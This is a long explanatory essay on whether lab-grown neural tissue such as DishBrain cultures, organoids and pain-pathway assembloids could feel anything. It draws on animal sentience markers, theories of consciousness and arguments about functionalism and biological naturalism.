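Learning doesn't require neurons either. *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when something taps it but stops contracting after repeated taps. This gradual loss of response to a repeated stimulus is called habituation. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) reports that the cell does this with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. The resemblance has limits, though. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein production had the opposite effect in *Stentor* to the one they have in animals.

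A cell might stop responding only because it is worn out. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the slime mould *Physarum*, describes an experiment that tested for this. The mould, a giant single cell, had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. It avoided the quinine at first but gradually stopped doing so over five days. When the researchers then gave it caffeine, which it also avoids, it responded as strongly as ever. A tired or damaged cell should have reacted less to both.

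Scientists disagree more about whether single cells can also connect one event with another. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire baited with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, and found that the cells later gathered on the wire even when it was clean. Critics replied that the bait had left bacteria in the water, so the cells may just have been going to the food. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* supports the critics with a replication in which stirring the water before the final test abolished the effect. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, think scientists dismissed Gelber too quickly. More recently, Refractor reported evidence that *Stentor* can learn associations, a result that surprised Gershman.

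A slime mould repeatedly exposed to quinine avoids it less by the fifth day, but few people think it has got used to the taste as a person gets used to coffee. If the majority is right, habituation, a gradual change in response to a repeated stimulus, is almost no evidence of experience, however useful it is to the organism.

The reasoning can be put as a simple formula. Let E be some observation, such as a rising score:

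odds of feeling after E = odds before E × P(E | feeling) / P(E | no feeling)

Learning Pong is evidence of feeling only to the extent that neural cultures that can feel are more likely to learn it than those that can't. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of cultures that could feel would learn Pong, and 80% of those that couldn't would too. The ratio is about 1.1, so someone who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a culture could feel should raise them to about 1.1 to 1,000 after seeing it learn. The spinal cords and slime moulds raise our estimate of the second percentage. They don't show that the culture feels nothing, and a culture that failed to learn could still have feelings that didn't affect its score.

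### Behavioural markers in animals

Researchers who study animals know that learning alone won't do, so they look for behaviour that is harder to explain without feeling. In 2021 Birch and four colleagues drew up eight criteria for a review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives, which the British government had commissioned. Three concern anatomy: whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, brain regions that integrate information, and connections between the two. The others ask whether:

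- painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to harm
- it trades the risk of harm against a possible reward
- it protects itself flexibly, for instance by tending or guarding a wound
- it learns associations, beyond habituation and sensitisation
- it seeks out painkillers when injured.

The more of these an animal meets, the stronger the case, and no single one is meant to be proof.

Trading harm against reward is one of the more persuasive behavioural signs of feeling. Hermit crabs that get small electric shocks inside their shells abandon a poor shell more readily than a good one. A fixed reflex would make them leave at the same level of shock whatever the shell's quality. The crabs' behaviour suggests that their nervous systems weigh the shock against the value of the shell, and one function of pain in humans seems to be to inform that kind of decision.

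Mason and Lavery ask which of these behaviours also occur where feeling seems to be absent. They look at plants, single cells, cut spinal cords, unaware people and decerebrate animals, in which surgeons have removed the cerebrum and some of the structures beneath it. Quite a few of the behaviours usually taken as signs of feeling occur in these cases.

| Apparent sign of feeling | Where it also occurs |
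|---|---|
| Less reaction after a painkiller | Rats with cut spinal cords, given morphine |
| Less reaction after a local anaesthetic | Mimosa leaves near a lit match, sprayed with lidocaine |
| Licking the site of an injury | Decerebrate rats |
| Eating more sugar when hungry | Decerebrate rats |
| Pecking only when a light signals food | Decerebrate pigeons |

The decerebrate animals are weaker evidence than the first two rows because they keep a brainstem. Birch proposes that precautions for organoids should begin once they have a functioning brainstem, and he treats theories on which the midbrain can support feeling as realistic. If one of those theories is right, some decerebrate rats may lick their wounds because the wounds hurt.

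Decerebrate rats turn, cry out and bite when an experimenter hurts them, but they go back to grooming once the stimulus stops. An intact rat keeps licking the injury, stays still and avoids the experimenter. A lasting change in behavior across different situations is therefore a better marker of feeling than an immediate reaction. Decerebrate rats also failed to learn to escape a tank of water by climbing onto a platform, which rats that had lost only the cortex could do.

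Mason and Lavery consider this kind of learning, in which an animal learns an arbitrary new action to get a result, one of the better candidate markers of sentience. Another is a form of self-report. Researchers have trained rats to press one lever after receiving a drug that causes anxiety and a different lever otherwise. The same rats press the "drug" lever when they meet a cat. They seem to be reporting how they feel, though a rat might be detecting some bodily state without feeling it, much as a person with blindsight can detect a moving shape without consciously seeing it.

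### A trade-off test for a neuron chip

Most of these markers, such as the painkiller test, have no counterpart in a monolayer culture. However, a laboratory could use existing equipment to test for a trade-off between harm and reward.

The test could use the grid in which Zhou and colleagues had neurons steer an agent towards food. Two routes lead to the food, a short one that crosses a "harmful" square and a long one that avoids it. Entering the square triggers random pulses, and reaching the food triggers a regular burst. The encoder and decoder stay fixed. The team first checks that the random pulses alone make the culture enter a square less often and that the burst alone makes it return more often. Then the team varies the strength of each independently, using new cultures and settings chosen in advance.

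A culture would pass if it took the short route less often as the random pulses got stronger, and went back to it when the burst at the end got longer. The team would have to record the choice at the fork, before any random pulses arrive, because the pulses might disrupt the firing and send the agent off course without the culture weighing them against the burst. Yoked cultures, which get the same pulses whichever way their agent goes, would show whether the link between the choice and the pulses mattered.

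Suppose a culture passed all this. A very simple learning rule would do the same. Let V be the strength of the tendency to take the short route, r the strengthening effect of the burst, h the weakening effect of the random pulses, and a small number such as a = 0.1 the speed of learning. After each trip,

V ← V + a(r − h − V)

so V drifts towards r − h. Say the long route has a fixed strength of 1, and the agent takes whichever route is stronger. With r = 5 and h = 3, V settles near 2 and the agent takes the short route. Raise h to 4.5 and V falls to 0.5, so it takes the long one. Raise r to 6 and V climbs to 1.5, and the agent goes back to the short route. This looks like weighing a cost against a benefit, and it consists of one stored number and a subtraction.

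Living neurons could make a trade-off like this without representing costs or benefits. The simpler explanation that Kagan and colleagues offer for the Pong results is that regular pulses strengthen recently active connections and irregular ones disrupt them. If so, the balance between these two effects would set how often the agent took each route. Hermit crabs might work this way too, but a crab also has a brain, receptors for harm and a body it has to keep alive, and each of these adds to the case that it can feel.

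A harder test would change the value of the food outside the maze. After training, the team would repeatedly deliver the "food" burst followed by random pulses, then return the culture to the fork with all feedback switched off. A system that had only stored V would keep choosing the short route, because V would not have changed. A system that chose the route because it led to the "food" burst might stop. Psychologists use this method, called devaluation, to distinguish goal-directed action from habit, and some suspect that goal-directed learning requires conscious feeling.

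Passing would rule out the one-number explanation, but not a slightly larger program that stored where each route leads and what each outcome is currently worth. Nobody has shown that such a program must feel anything. Human evidence hasn't settled the question so far either. People who have just eaten their fill of one food work less hard for it even when the picture announcing it is shown too briefly to see. But they had been told what to do, so this doesn't show whether someone could learn the action from rewards they weren't aware of. Mason and Lavery propose testing this by giving people several levers and buttons, attaching rewards and penalties too faint to notice, and seeing whether preferences develop. If they did, preferences learned by neurons in a dish would lose most of their value as evidence. If they never did, the trade-off and devaluation tests would deserve more weight than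 they have now.

### Pain and the pathway that carries its signals

Pain is the feeling people worry about most in neurons grown in a dish, and laboratories have already built part of the machinery for it. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or an experience resembling that. The association adds in its notes that pain and nociception differ, and that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain. It also warns that a person or animal who can't communicate may still be in pain.

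*By re-creating neural pathway in dish* (Goldman, 2025) describes the most complete version of this machinery so far, built by Ji-il Kim, Kent Imaizumi, Sergiu Paşca and colleagues at Stanford and published in *Nature* in April 2025. Signals of harm normally pass from sensory neurons near the spine to the spinal cord, then to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and on to the cortex. The team grew an organoid for each of these four stages, each with close to a million cells, and laid them side by side in order. After about 100 days, the organoids had fused into a chain roughly a centimetre long. Waves of activity then began to travel from the sensory end to the cortical end without any outside trigger.

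The team applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, to the sensory organoid, and it immediately set off such waves. Earlier work had reached only the first stage of the pathway. *Modelling skeletal pain harnessing tissue engineering* describes a spinal organoid on a chip that responded to capsaicin, mustard oil, heat and velvet ant venom.

The team also altered Nav1.7, a channel in the membrane of sensory neurons that helps them fire. Some people inherit a variant that makes them painfully oversensitive, and others inherit a broken version and can't feel pain. Assembloids with the first variant produced waves more often. In assembloids without a working channel, the sensory neurons still fired when the team applied a chemical that causes pain, but the other three organoids no longer joined in a coordinated wave.

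The assembloid demonstrably detected a harmful chemical and passed a signal from one group of neurons to the next, which is nociception. A change that abolishes pain in people also abolished something in the dish, but this does not show that what was lost in the dish was pain, because a change early in a pathway affects everything after it. For example, closing the eyelids stops a person from seeing, although seeing does not happen in the eyelids.

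Paşca says the assembloids don't feel pain, because they lack the other brain regions that turn their signals into something unpleasant. In *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish*, Sitaraman quotes Kirsty Bannister, a pain researcher outside the team, who agrees that the assembloids can't model the experience of pain. Sitaraman attributes this to the lack of a descending pathway, through which the brain adjusts the signals coming up from the spinal cord.

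The lack of descending fibres doesn't rule out pain. Grau and colleagues report that damage to these fibres removes a brake on pain signals in the spinal cord and makes chronic pain more likely. The missing brain regions are a better reason to doubt that the assembloid feels pain, as is the tissue's immaturity, which Paşca compares to an early stage of fetal development. But scientists disagree about which regions pain requires, so it's unclear how much the missing ones matter. The assembloid also contains thalamic and cortical tissue, which the severed spinal cord does not, so we can't automatically apply the confident conclusion about the cord to the assembloid.

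### Whether the training pulses feel good or bad

Engineers often use "reward" and "punishment" for the feedback in a closed-loop system, such as DishBrain's regular bursts and random pulses. In psychology, a reinforcer is anything that makes the behaviour it follows more likely, whether or not anyone enjoys it. The bursts may be reinforcers in that sense, but saying that the feedback feels good or bad to the system is a further claim.

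Even in people, reacting or learning can occur without feeling. Mason and Lavery cite an experiment in which former opioid users kept pressing a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing from them. In the spinal cord experiments, Grau and colleagues found that the start of the shock strengthened the rat's leg response, while its end made no difference. The obvious explanation, that the leg stays up because this brings relief from the shock, is therefore wrong about how the learning worked, whether or not anything felt unpleasant.

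One argument for taking the random pulses more seriously starts from the theory behind DishBrain. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that if the neuroscientific assumptions of DishBrain's creators are right, the design may risk creating artificial suffering. The worry is clearest if we add the premise that unpleasantness is simply what it feels like for a system to fail to avoid unpredictable input. The noise after every miss would then be unpleasant by design, and the training would work because of that unpleasantness.

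The argument depends almost entirely on the extra premise. The Pong experiments tested whether unpredictable feedback changes firing, and their results would have been the same whether or not a rise in free energy feels like anything. The measurements also don't fit the premise neatly. If disordered firing measured distress, silence after a miss would have been a harsher punishment than random pulses, because it disordered the firing more, yet the cultures learned less from it. Still, Milford and colleagues have a point about consistency, because researchers who think that free energy explains feeling as well as learning can't just call the word "sentience" a technicality.

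An experiment could at least test whether each kind of pulse has a fixed effect on the cells, reinforcing or discouraging whatever response it follows. The team would swap the pulses, so that hits brought the random pulses and misses brought the regular burst. If the cultures then learned to miss, the regular burst would be a reinforcer because of its effect on the tissue, regardless of what the engineers had called it. The team could then test whether the same burst could strengthen many different responses, at different electrodes and in different games, as food can for a hungry rat. If it could, the burst would play part of the role that pleasure plays in an animal. This still wouldn't show that the culture felt anything, and the lever-pressing for unfelt morphine suggests that a reinforcer can work without a feeling.

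The random pulses don't act on pain receptors, because cortical neurons have none. The Stanford assembloid does contain neurons of the kind that detect harm, but the team didn't train it. A laboratory could combine the two designs so that every wrong move stimulates the sensory organoid. The tissue would then receive the signals that normally lead to pain and learn to avoid them, but a rat's spinal cord can do both even when cut off from the brain.

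## Are living neurons necessary for feeling, and are they enough?

A rat's severed spinal cord consists of living neurons. If it feels nothing, as the evidence suggests, then living neurons aren't enough for feeling. They might still be necessary. Some philosophers and neuroscientists suspect that no computer chip could feel anything because it is made of the wrong material, but nobody has shown this. If they are right, cloned neurons have an advantage over chips, but a limited one, because about four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain seem to add nothing to experience even though they are alive too.

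### Organisation or material

Functionalism is the view that a mental state depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury usually causes and that makes an animal guard the wound, avoid whatever hurt it and want the state to end. Anything with a state that played the same role would be in pain. What a system does includes its functional organisation, which is the pattern in which inputs, internal states and outputs cause one another. Two systems that behave alike can still differ in this organisation.

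Computational functionalists add that the relevant organisation is a computation, so any machine running the right program would have the experience. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about a third of respondents favoured functionalism about consciousness, more than favoured any other view.

Biological naturalists think that consciousness requires some property of living things. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* calls this the biological requirement, the claim that having experiences requires having biological states. This doesn't imply that everything alive is conscious, so a biological naturalist can consistently deny that grass, bacteria or a dish of neurons has any experiences.

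Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two reasons for holding this view. Some people think living tissue can do things that computers can't, so no computer will ever match even a frog. Others think a computer might match the frog in every important respect and still feel nothing. IAI's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* takes the first position and explicitly rejects the second. On the first position, neurons have an advantage over computers because of what they can do, but neurons in a dish may not be doing those things.

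These views are about phenomenal consciousness, and sentience requires everything that phenomenal consciousness requires. But even if a sheet of neurons were enough for some faint experience, it might not be enough for pain.

### What a living neuron might have that a chip lacks

The best-known argument for biological naturalism is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, which is retold in *The problem with AI consciousness* (Walter and Zbinden, 2022). A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in Chinese texts, and the person uses the rules to choose which symbols to send back. The answers look fluent, but the person doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, and that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He meant that brain tissue produces a mind roughly as a stomach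 produces digestion.

Functionalists usually reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole may understand Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker does even though none of their individual neurons do. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. A functionalist can say that the memorised program would understand Chinese without the person knowing, which sounds odd but isn't obviously wrong.

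Whichever side of that exchange is right, Searle didn't identify the causal powers he thought brains use to produce minds, so a laboratory can't check whether a culture has them. He also didn't claim that any clump of brain cells has the powers of a brain. Similarly, a sheet of stomach cells can't digest a meal, even though it is made of the right material.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth offers a more specific proposal in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He starts from the fact that living cells continually rebuild their own parts, including the membrane that separates them from their surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A computer produces outputs but doesn't rebuild its own parts as a cell does.

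Seth connects self-production to experience through a theory that what a person perceives is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body's own condition, and they mainly serve to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods come from these guesses, which would explain why they feel good or bad. He then argues that even single cells work to stay alive. For example, one study suggests that some of a neuron's spikes protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, the same spike can both signal to other neurons and help maintain the cell, whereas engineers design computers so that the software doesn't depend on such physical details of the hardware.

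Seth also argues that a computer simulating a brain need not be conscious, just as a computer simulating a rainstorm doesn't get wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Both are right about their own examples, but neither example settles whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition.

Other critics question whether self-maintenance is special to life. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth considers might not be unique to living systems. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* describes an imaginary robot that watches its shell for cracks, repairs them, replaces its own processors and builds copies of itself. The robot seems to meet a minimal definition of autopoiesis, although it doesn't remake itself molecule by molecule as a cell does. Seth could insist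 that only chemical self-production counts, but he would then need to explain why the chemical level matters for feeling.

Part of Seth's case is open to experiment. He cites measures of whether a system's large-scale activity can be predicted without knowing the details beneath it. If X is the pattern of spikes in a culture and M is the chemistry inside its cells, spikes are self-contained in this sense when

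I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Mₜ | Xₜ) = 0

The left-hand side measures, in bits, how much information the present chemistry adds about the next spikes when the present spikes are already known. For the steps of a program on a working computer, the equivalent figure is zero by design. A laboratory could estimate it for cloned neurons by recording spikes and, say, oxygen use together, then checking whether the oxygen readings improve its predictions. The electrodes would have to record nearly every spike, because otherwise the oxygen readings might improve the predictions only by reflecting spikes the electrodes missed. A figure well above zero would mean that a model built from spikes alone leaves out something that affects the culture's activity, but it wouldn't show that the culture, or anything else with such a figure, has experiences.

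Each neuron in a dish meets Seth's own standard, because it metabolises and maintains itself, but it isn't clear that the network as a whole does. Technicians replace its nutrient fluid, an incubator keeps it warm, and it gets the same amount of food whether it wins or loses at Pong. If the whole system has to be alive, with a body to look after, then living cells aren't enough.

The philosopher Ned Block defends a requirement that a culture meets more easily. His 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* distinguishes roles from realizers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, such as adding two numbers. A realizer is the mechanism that carries it out, such as a set of gears or an electronic circuit. Functionalists think the role is enough for consciousness. Block thinks the mechanism may matter too, though in a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll he called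 this only as plausible as the functionalist view and said he had no really strong evidence for it. He also distanced himself from Seth's focus on material, suggesting that a neuron that used different ions might do just as well if it worked in a similar way.

Block's main candidate is chemical signalling in the brain. At most junctions between cortical neurons, a spike releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post on the paper, Block considers whether this matters because it lets neurons inhibit one another, but he admits that some purely electrical junctions do that too. He also considers learning, which in animal brains relies on chemical junctions. A further hint comes from evolution. Comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree, have a nerve net that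 works largely without chemical junctions, while insects and mammals use both electrical and chemical signalling. But this could just mean that chemical signalling helps a nervous system learn, and that learning led to complex behaviour.

The blog's author replies that every realizer fills a role at some lower level. If a chemical matters because it changes how readily the next cell fires, an artificial part with the same effect should work just as well. If it matters in some other way, Block hasn't yet explained how, and he agrees that explaining why biology is crucial would take a breakthrough.

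Cloned neurons form chemical junctions, so they fit Block's proposal better than any existing chip does. But the neurons in a severed spinal cord have them too. Block's proposal is about how a system carries out the computations that go with consciousness, so a culture of cloned neurons would still have to carry out those computations.

Walter and Zbinden tie consciousness to neurons more directly than Seth or Block do. In their account, genes shape the layout of the nervous system, the layout shapes its activity, and the activity produces consciousness. They conclude that there will never be consciousness "the way we know it" without the physiology of neurons and the complex brain structures they form. To support this kind of theory, they note that damage to the brain's language areas impairs language.

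A functionalist can accept that evidence, since it shows only that human minds depend on human brains. Similarly, a petrol car stops if its spark plugs are removed, but electric cars run without any. Walter and Zbinden expect the objection that a machine might have a different kind of consciousness. They answer that the word "consciousness" properly applies only to a personal self with subjective experiences. This makes their conclusion partly a matter of definition, and the definition could exclude a simple creature that had pains but no sense of self. Even on their view, a flat layer of cloned neurons falls short, because it has human genes and neural physiology but no complex brain structure.

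A more general reply to biological naturalism appeals to alien life. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, assume that at least a thousand technological civilisations arise over the life of the observable universe, or one per billion galaxies. They argue that these species probably differ from us in basic chemistry. If these species plan, communicate and cooperate as richly as humans do, it would be a strange coincidence for only the ones built like us to have experiences.

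This argument makes it hard to believe that consciousness needs exactly our kind of neuron. It is weaker against Seth's view, which ties consciousness to life, because the aliens are presumably alive. Schwitzgebel also concedes in his book that nothing follows directly about silicon chips. The argument doesn't support the claim that neurons in a dish are sentient, because it applies to species with sophisticated behaviour.

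### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the classic argument that material doesn't matter. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences, such as the look of red. Chalmers argues that if a system has experiences, any other system with the same functional organisation, down to a fine enough level of detail, has the same experiences. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance.

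The "fading qualia" part of the argument assumes the opposite and tries to show that this leads somewhere absurd.

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a person's brain would feel nothing, although it had exactly the same functional organisation.
2. Replace the person's neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to every input exactly as its neuron would have done. The series starts with the person and ends with the duplicate.
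3. Somewhere along the series, experience disappears. If it disappears all at once, then a single neuron makes the difference between a full, vivid experience and none, which is hard to believe.
4. If it fades gradually, there is a stage at which the person watches a basketball game and has only a dim pink experience of the bright red shirts.
5. The organisation hasn't changed, so the person still says, and apparently believes, that the shirts look bright red. This person is awake and rational but wrong about almost everything they are experiencing.
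6. Chalmers finds that implausible, so he rejects the supposition that the duplicate would feel nothing.

The duplicate might instead have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. Chalmers answers this with his "dancing qualia" argument, which divides the replacement of neurons with chips into ten stages, each covering a tenth of the brain. Since the experiences at the two ends are so different, the experiences at some two neighbouring stages must differ substantially. In a brain at the earlier of these stages, the next batch of chips is installed as a backup, with a switch that passes control between the chips and the neurons they duplicate. Flipping the switch back and forth should make the colours the person sees alternate. But the brain's organisation stays the same throughout, so the person can't say or even think that anything changed. Chalmers thinks it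 very unlikely that someone's experiences could change like this without their noticing.

Seth reports Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on material, it would change during the replacement, and the person might not notice, because experience can change without the change itself being experienced. *AI and Consciousness* similarly argues that the person's reports can't be evidence that consciousness survives, because the chips guarantee the same reports either way. This seems right, and it leaves the argument with only the intuition that a healthy mind couldn't be so badly wrong about itself. It is hard to know how far to trust that intuition in a situation nobody has ever been in.

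Other critics doubt that the chips are possible. Seth and Schwitzgebel draw on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who lists what a replacement would have to copy. The length of a neuron's fibres affects the timing of its signals. The gas nitric oxide spreads through cell membranes and acts on structures inside the cell, so the chip would have to detect it in a huge number of places. Schwitzgebel suspects that only another biological neuron could match a neuron's behaviour exactly. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation.

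Suppose a surgeon could replace each neuron in a person's brain with a clone that had the same shape, connections, connection strengths and internal state. Neither a functionalist nor a biological naturalist would have any reason to expect the person's experience to fade. But the swap preserves experience only because each clone takes the exact place of the neuron it replaces. If the surgeon scattered the same clones over a chip and let them connect on their own, they would keep their genes and physiology but lose the organisation of the person's brain.

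Under Chalmers's principle, a functional duplicate of a conscious system is also conscious. A laboratory culture grown from cloned neurons, like the scattered cells, isn't a functional duplicate of any brain, so the principle doesn't show that it is conscious. The principle doesn't count against the culture either, because a difference in organisation doesn't imply a lack of experience. An octopus's brain is organised very differently from a human's, and many scientists think octopuses feel pain.

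A functionalist still has to say which features of a brain's organisation matter, and theories of consciousness disagree about this. If only coarse features matter, neural tissue could have them without duplicating a brain, but a computer program probably could too. If very fine features matter, cultured neurons are less likely to have them by accident.

### Why counting neurons settles little

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, is evidence that living neurons are not enough for experience. Birch says it has 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet there is no evidence that it generates conscious experience and strong evidence that it doesn't. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements, but their cognitive development can otherwise be normal.

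People without a cerebellum show that the rest of the brain can function without one, but as with the spinal cord, such cases don't show that a cerebellum feels nothing on its own. Still, someone who thinks that any large mass of living neurons has experiences would have to accept that the cerebellum is a second subject of experience in most people.

Cortical neurons may be special when it comes to feeling, which would matter here because many of the cells in DishBrain and in organoids are cortical. But Birch points out that neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of cortical tissue for many years without anyone suggesting that the samples might be sentient. He thinks this justifies a default scepticism about neural tissue outside an animal.

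The slices are weaker evidence than the cerebellum, because nobody has shown that slices feel nothing. They mainly matter because anyone who worries about cultures but not slices has to explain the difference. It could be that a culture lives for months, develops its own patterns of activity and, in a closed loop, receives feedback on what it does. These are facts about how the tissue develops and works, not about the type of cell, which can't be the difference.

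General anaesthesia is better evidence that living neurons aren't enough for feeling. A deeply anaesthetised person usually has no experiences, although their cortical neurons are still alive and wired together as before. So even a complete human cortex isn't enough unless it is active in the right way. *Does neural computation feel like something?* notes that in the waking brain, too, some levels of processing give rise to experience and others don't, for reasons that remain unclear.

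Neuron counts also seem to allow a direct comparison between cultures and animals.

| System | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| CL1 culture in the Doom demonstration | 200,000 neurons |
| DishBrain culture | 800,000 to 1 million cells |
| Bee | 1 million neurons |
| Some existing brain organoids | about the same as a bee |
| Organoids that researchers hope to build | 10 million neurons |
| Human cortex | 16 billion neurons |
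| Human cerebellum | 69 billion neurons |

The DishBrain figure is a count of cells, some of which may not be neurons, so the match with a bee is rough. Even an exact match would mean little, because DishBrain's neurons formed a flat layer without the specialised regions of a bee's brain or its connections to eyes, antennae, wings and legs. Birch regards bees as sentience candidates, his term for systems whose sentience is a realistic possibility that policy shouldn't ignore, but the case for them rests on how their brains work and what they do.

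Systems with the same number of neurons can be wired in very different ways. Ten neurons have 90 possible one-way connections, since each can connect to the nine others. If each connection is either present or absent, there are 2⁹⁰ possible wiring patterns, or about 10²⁷, even ignoring the strength of the connections and the type of each neuron. A million neurons could form anything from a bee's brain to a collection of cells that never signal to one another.

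Sentience may require some minimum number of neurons. If bees are sentient, that minimum is no more than about a million, roughly the number in DishBrain. If they aren't, it could be much higher. Either way, reaching the minimum wouldn't be enough to make a system sentient, as the cerebellum shows. So it's a mistake to dismiss a culture because it has far fewer neurons than a human brain, or to worry about it because it has as many as a bee's.

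### How cloned neurons compare with silicon

Biological naturalists can dismiss the idea of a sentient computer program without examining how the program works, because in their view it runs on the wrong kind of hardware. They can't dismiss a neural culture for that reason, since it is made of living neurons.

| System | Would a functionalist expect experience? | Would a biological naturalist? |
|---|---|---|
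| A program on ordinary chips | Only if it has the right organisation | No |
| An exact silicon duplicate of a working brain | Yes | No, or thinks it can't exist |
| A brain with each neuron swapped for a matching clone | Yes | Yes |
| Cloned neurons grown in a dish | Only if they have the right organisation | Only if they have the right organisation |

For Seth, the last answer may also depend on whether the whole system counts as alive.

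It doesn't follow that a culture is more likely to feel something than an advanced AI system is. Let b be the probability that experience requires living tissue. Let s be the probability that the AI system has the right organisation, and d the probability that the culture has it. Assume that these are independent, and that the right organisation in the right material is enough. Then

P(AI system has experiences) = (1 − b) × s

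P(culture has experiences) = d

If, for illustration, b is 50%, s is 2% and d is 0.1%, the AI system has a 1% chance of having experiences, even after doubt about its material has halved that chance. This is ten times the culture's chance. With the same s and d, someone would have to be more than 95% sure that experience needs living tissue to consider the culture more likely to have experiences.

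It is hard to tell whether s is larger than d. Schwitzgebel notes that most of the leading scientific candidates for what consciousness requires, such as monitoring one's own mental states or integrating large amounts of information, seem like things ordinary computers could do in principle. A flat layer of neurons that improves at Pong for a few minutes shows little sign of monitoring itself. But the neurons do many things at once that a program would have to imitate step by step, and nobody knows whether that matters. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* compares artificial networks with living cultures trained through feedback and concludes that the ability to learn doesn't settle whether either has experiences.

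According to the blog post on his paper, Block suggests that theories based on computation will tend to favour AI systems over simple animals such as insects, while theories based on biological mechanisms may do the reverse. A neural culture compares poorly on either approach. It has the same kind of cells as an insect but lacks an insect's brain, and its range of abilities is far narrower than an advanced AI system's.

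Systems like the CL1 also combine living neurons with a chip. *Diverse Intelligence*, a reply to Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as one reason to doubt that anyone can convincingly say which materials could support consciousness. In the Doom demonstration, a functionalist could treat the whole loop of software and neurons as the thing that might have experiences, since the relevant organisation may run through both the chip and the tissue. A biological naturalist would look only at the neurons. If engineers made the software more sophisticated, the functionalist might think the loop more likely to have experiences, while the biological naturalist would ask whether the neurons had changed.

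## What do the leading theories of consciousness say about grown neural tissue?

Integrated information theory is the only leading theory that clearly implies that today's grown neural tissue has experiences, and it implies the same about almost any network whose parts affect one another. The other theories require kinds of organisation that current cultures and organoids lack, or that nobody has found in them. No theory has enough evidence to settle the question for tissue outside a brain.

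Functionalism leaves open which features of a brain's organisation matter for experience, and most of these theories are attempts to identify them. They are theories of phenomenal consciousness, so tissue that satisfied one of them might still feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant. The midbrain theories are the exception, because they start from feelings. Few theorists have said whether tissue in a dish could be conscious, so several of the verdicts below are inferences from what each theory requires.

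| Theory | What it requires | Monolayer | Cortical organoid | Multi-region assembloid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Parts that affect one another, so that cutting them apart loses information | Yes, perhaps only in small clusters | Yes, to some small degree | Yes, as one subject or several |
| Global workspace | A shared system that makes selected information available to many specialised ones | No | No | Not yet, but possible in principle |
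| Recurrent processing | Sensory stages in which later ones send signals back to earlier ones | Probably not | Unclear | The closest candidate |
| Higher-order | Representations of the system's own mental states | No | No | No |
| Midbrain | A working upper brainstem | No | No | Only if it includes one |

### Integrated information in two units

The neuroscientist and psychiatrist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in the early 2000s. It starts from two features of experience. Each experience carries a lot of information because it rules out a vast number of others, and each comes as a whole, since nobody can see the left half of a scene separately from the right. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, use a digital camera to explain why the second feature matters. A sensor made of a million on-off light detectors could enter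 a different state for every frame of every film ever made. But the detectors don't affect one another, so the camera would work just as well if someone cut the sensor into a million pieces. The theory identifies consciousness with the information that a system would lose if someone cut it up.

The 2008 measure of this loss, φ (phi), applies to networks of units that are either on (1) or off (0). Suppose that at every step, units A and B each take the value the other just had. A is now on and B is off.

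1. Before anyone looks at the present state, the four possible previous states (00, 01, 10 and 11, with A's value first) count as equally likely. That is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty.
2. Given the whole pair, only one previous state is possible. A is on now, so B was on, and B is off now, so A was off. The previous state was 01, and the pair has removed all 2 bits of uncertainty.
3. Now cut the pair apart, and let random noise replace the input that each unit got from the other. A's present value no longer depends on A's past, so it carries no information about whether A was on. The same goes for B. Between them, the separated units leave all four previous states equally likely.

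The measure compares the two results:

φ = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)]

The sum runs over the previous states s, each of which has probability p(s) given the whole and q(s) given the separated parts. Here p is 1 for the state 01 and 0 for the others, while q is ¼ for all four, so φ = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

If each unit copies only itself, the present state again leaves just one possible previous state, in this case 10, which removes 2 bits of uncertainty. But each unit now removes 1 bit on its own, so cutting the pair apart makes no difference. Both p and q are 1 for the state 10, and φ = log₂ 1 = 0.

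For a larger network, the method looks for the weakest link, which is the division into parts that loses the least information after correcting for the sizes of the parts. A group of units with φ above zero counts as a single entity, which Balduzzi and Tononi call a complex, unless it is part of a larger group with a higher φ.

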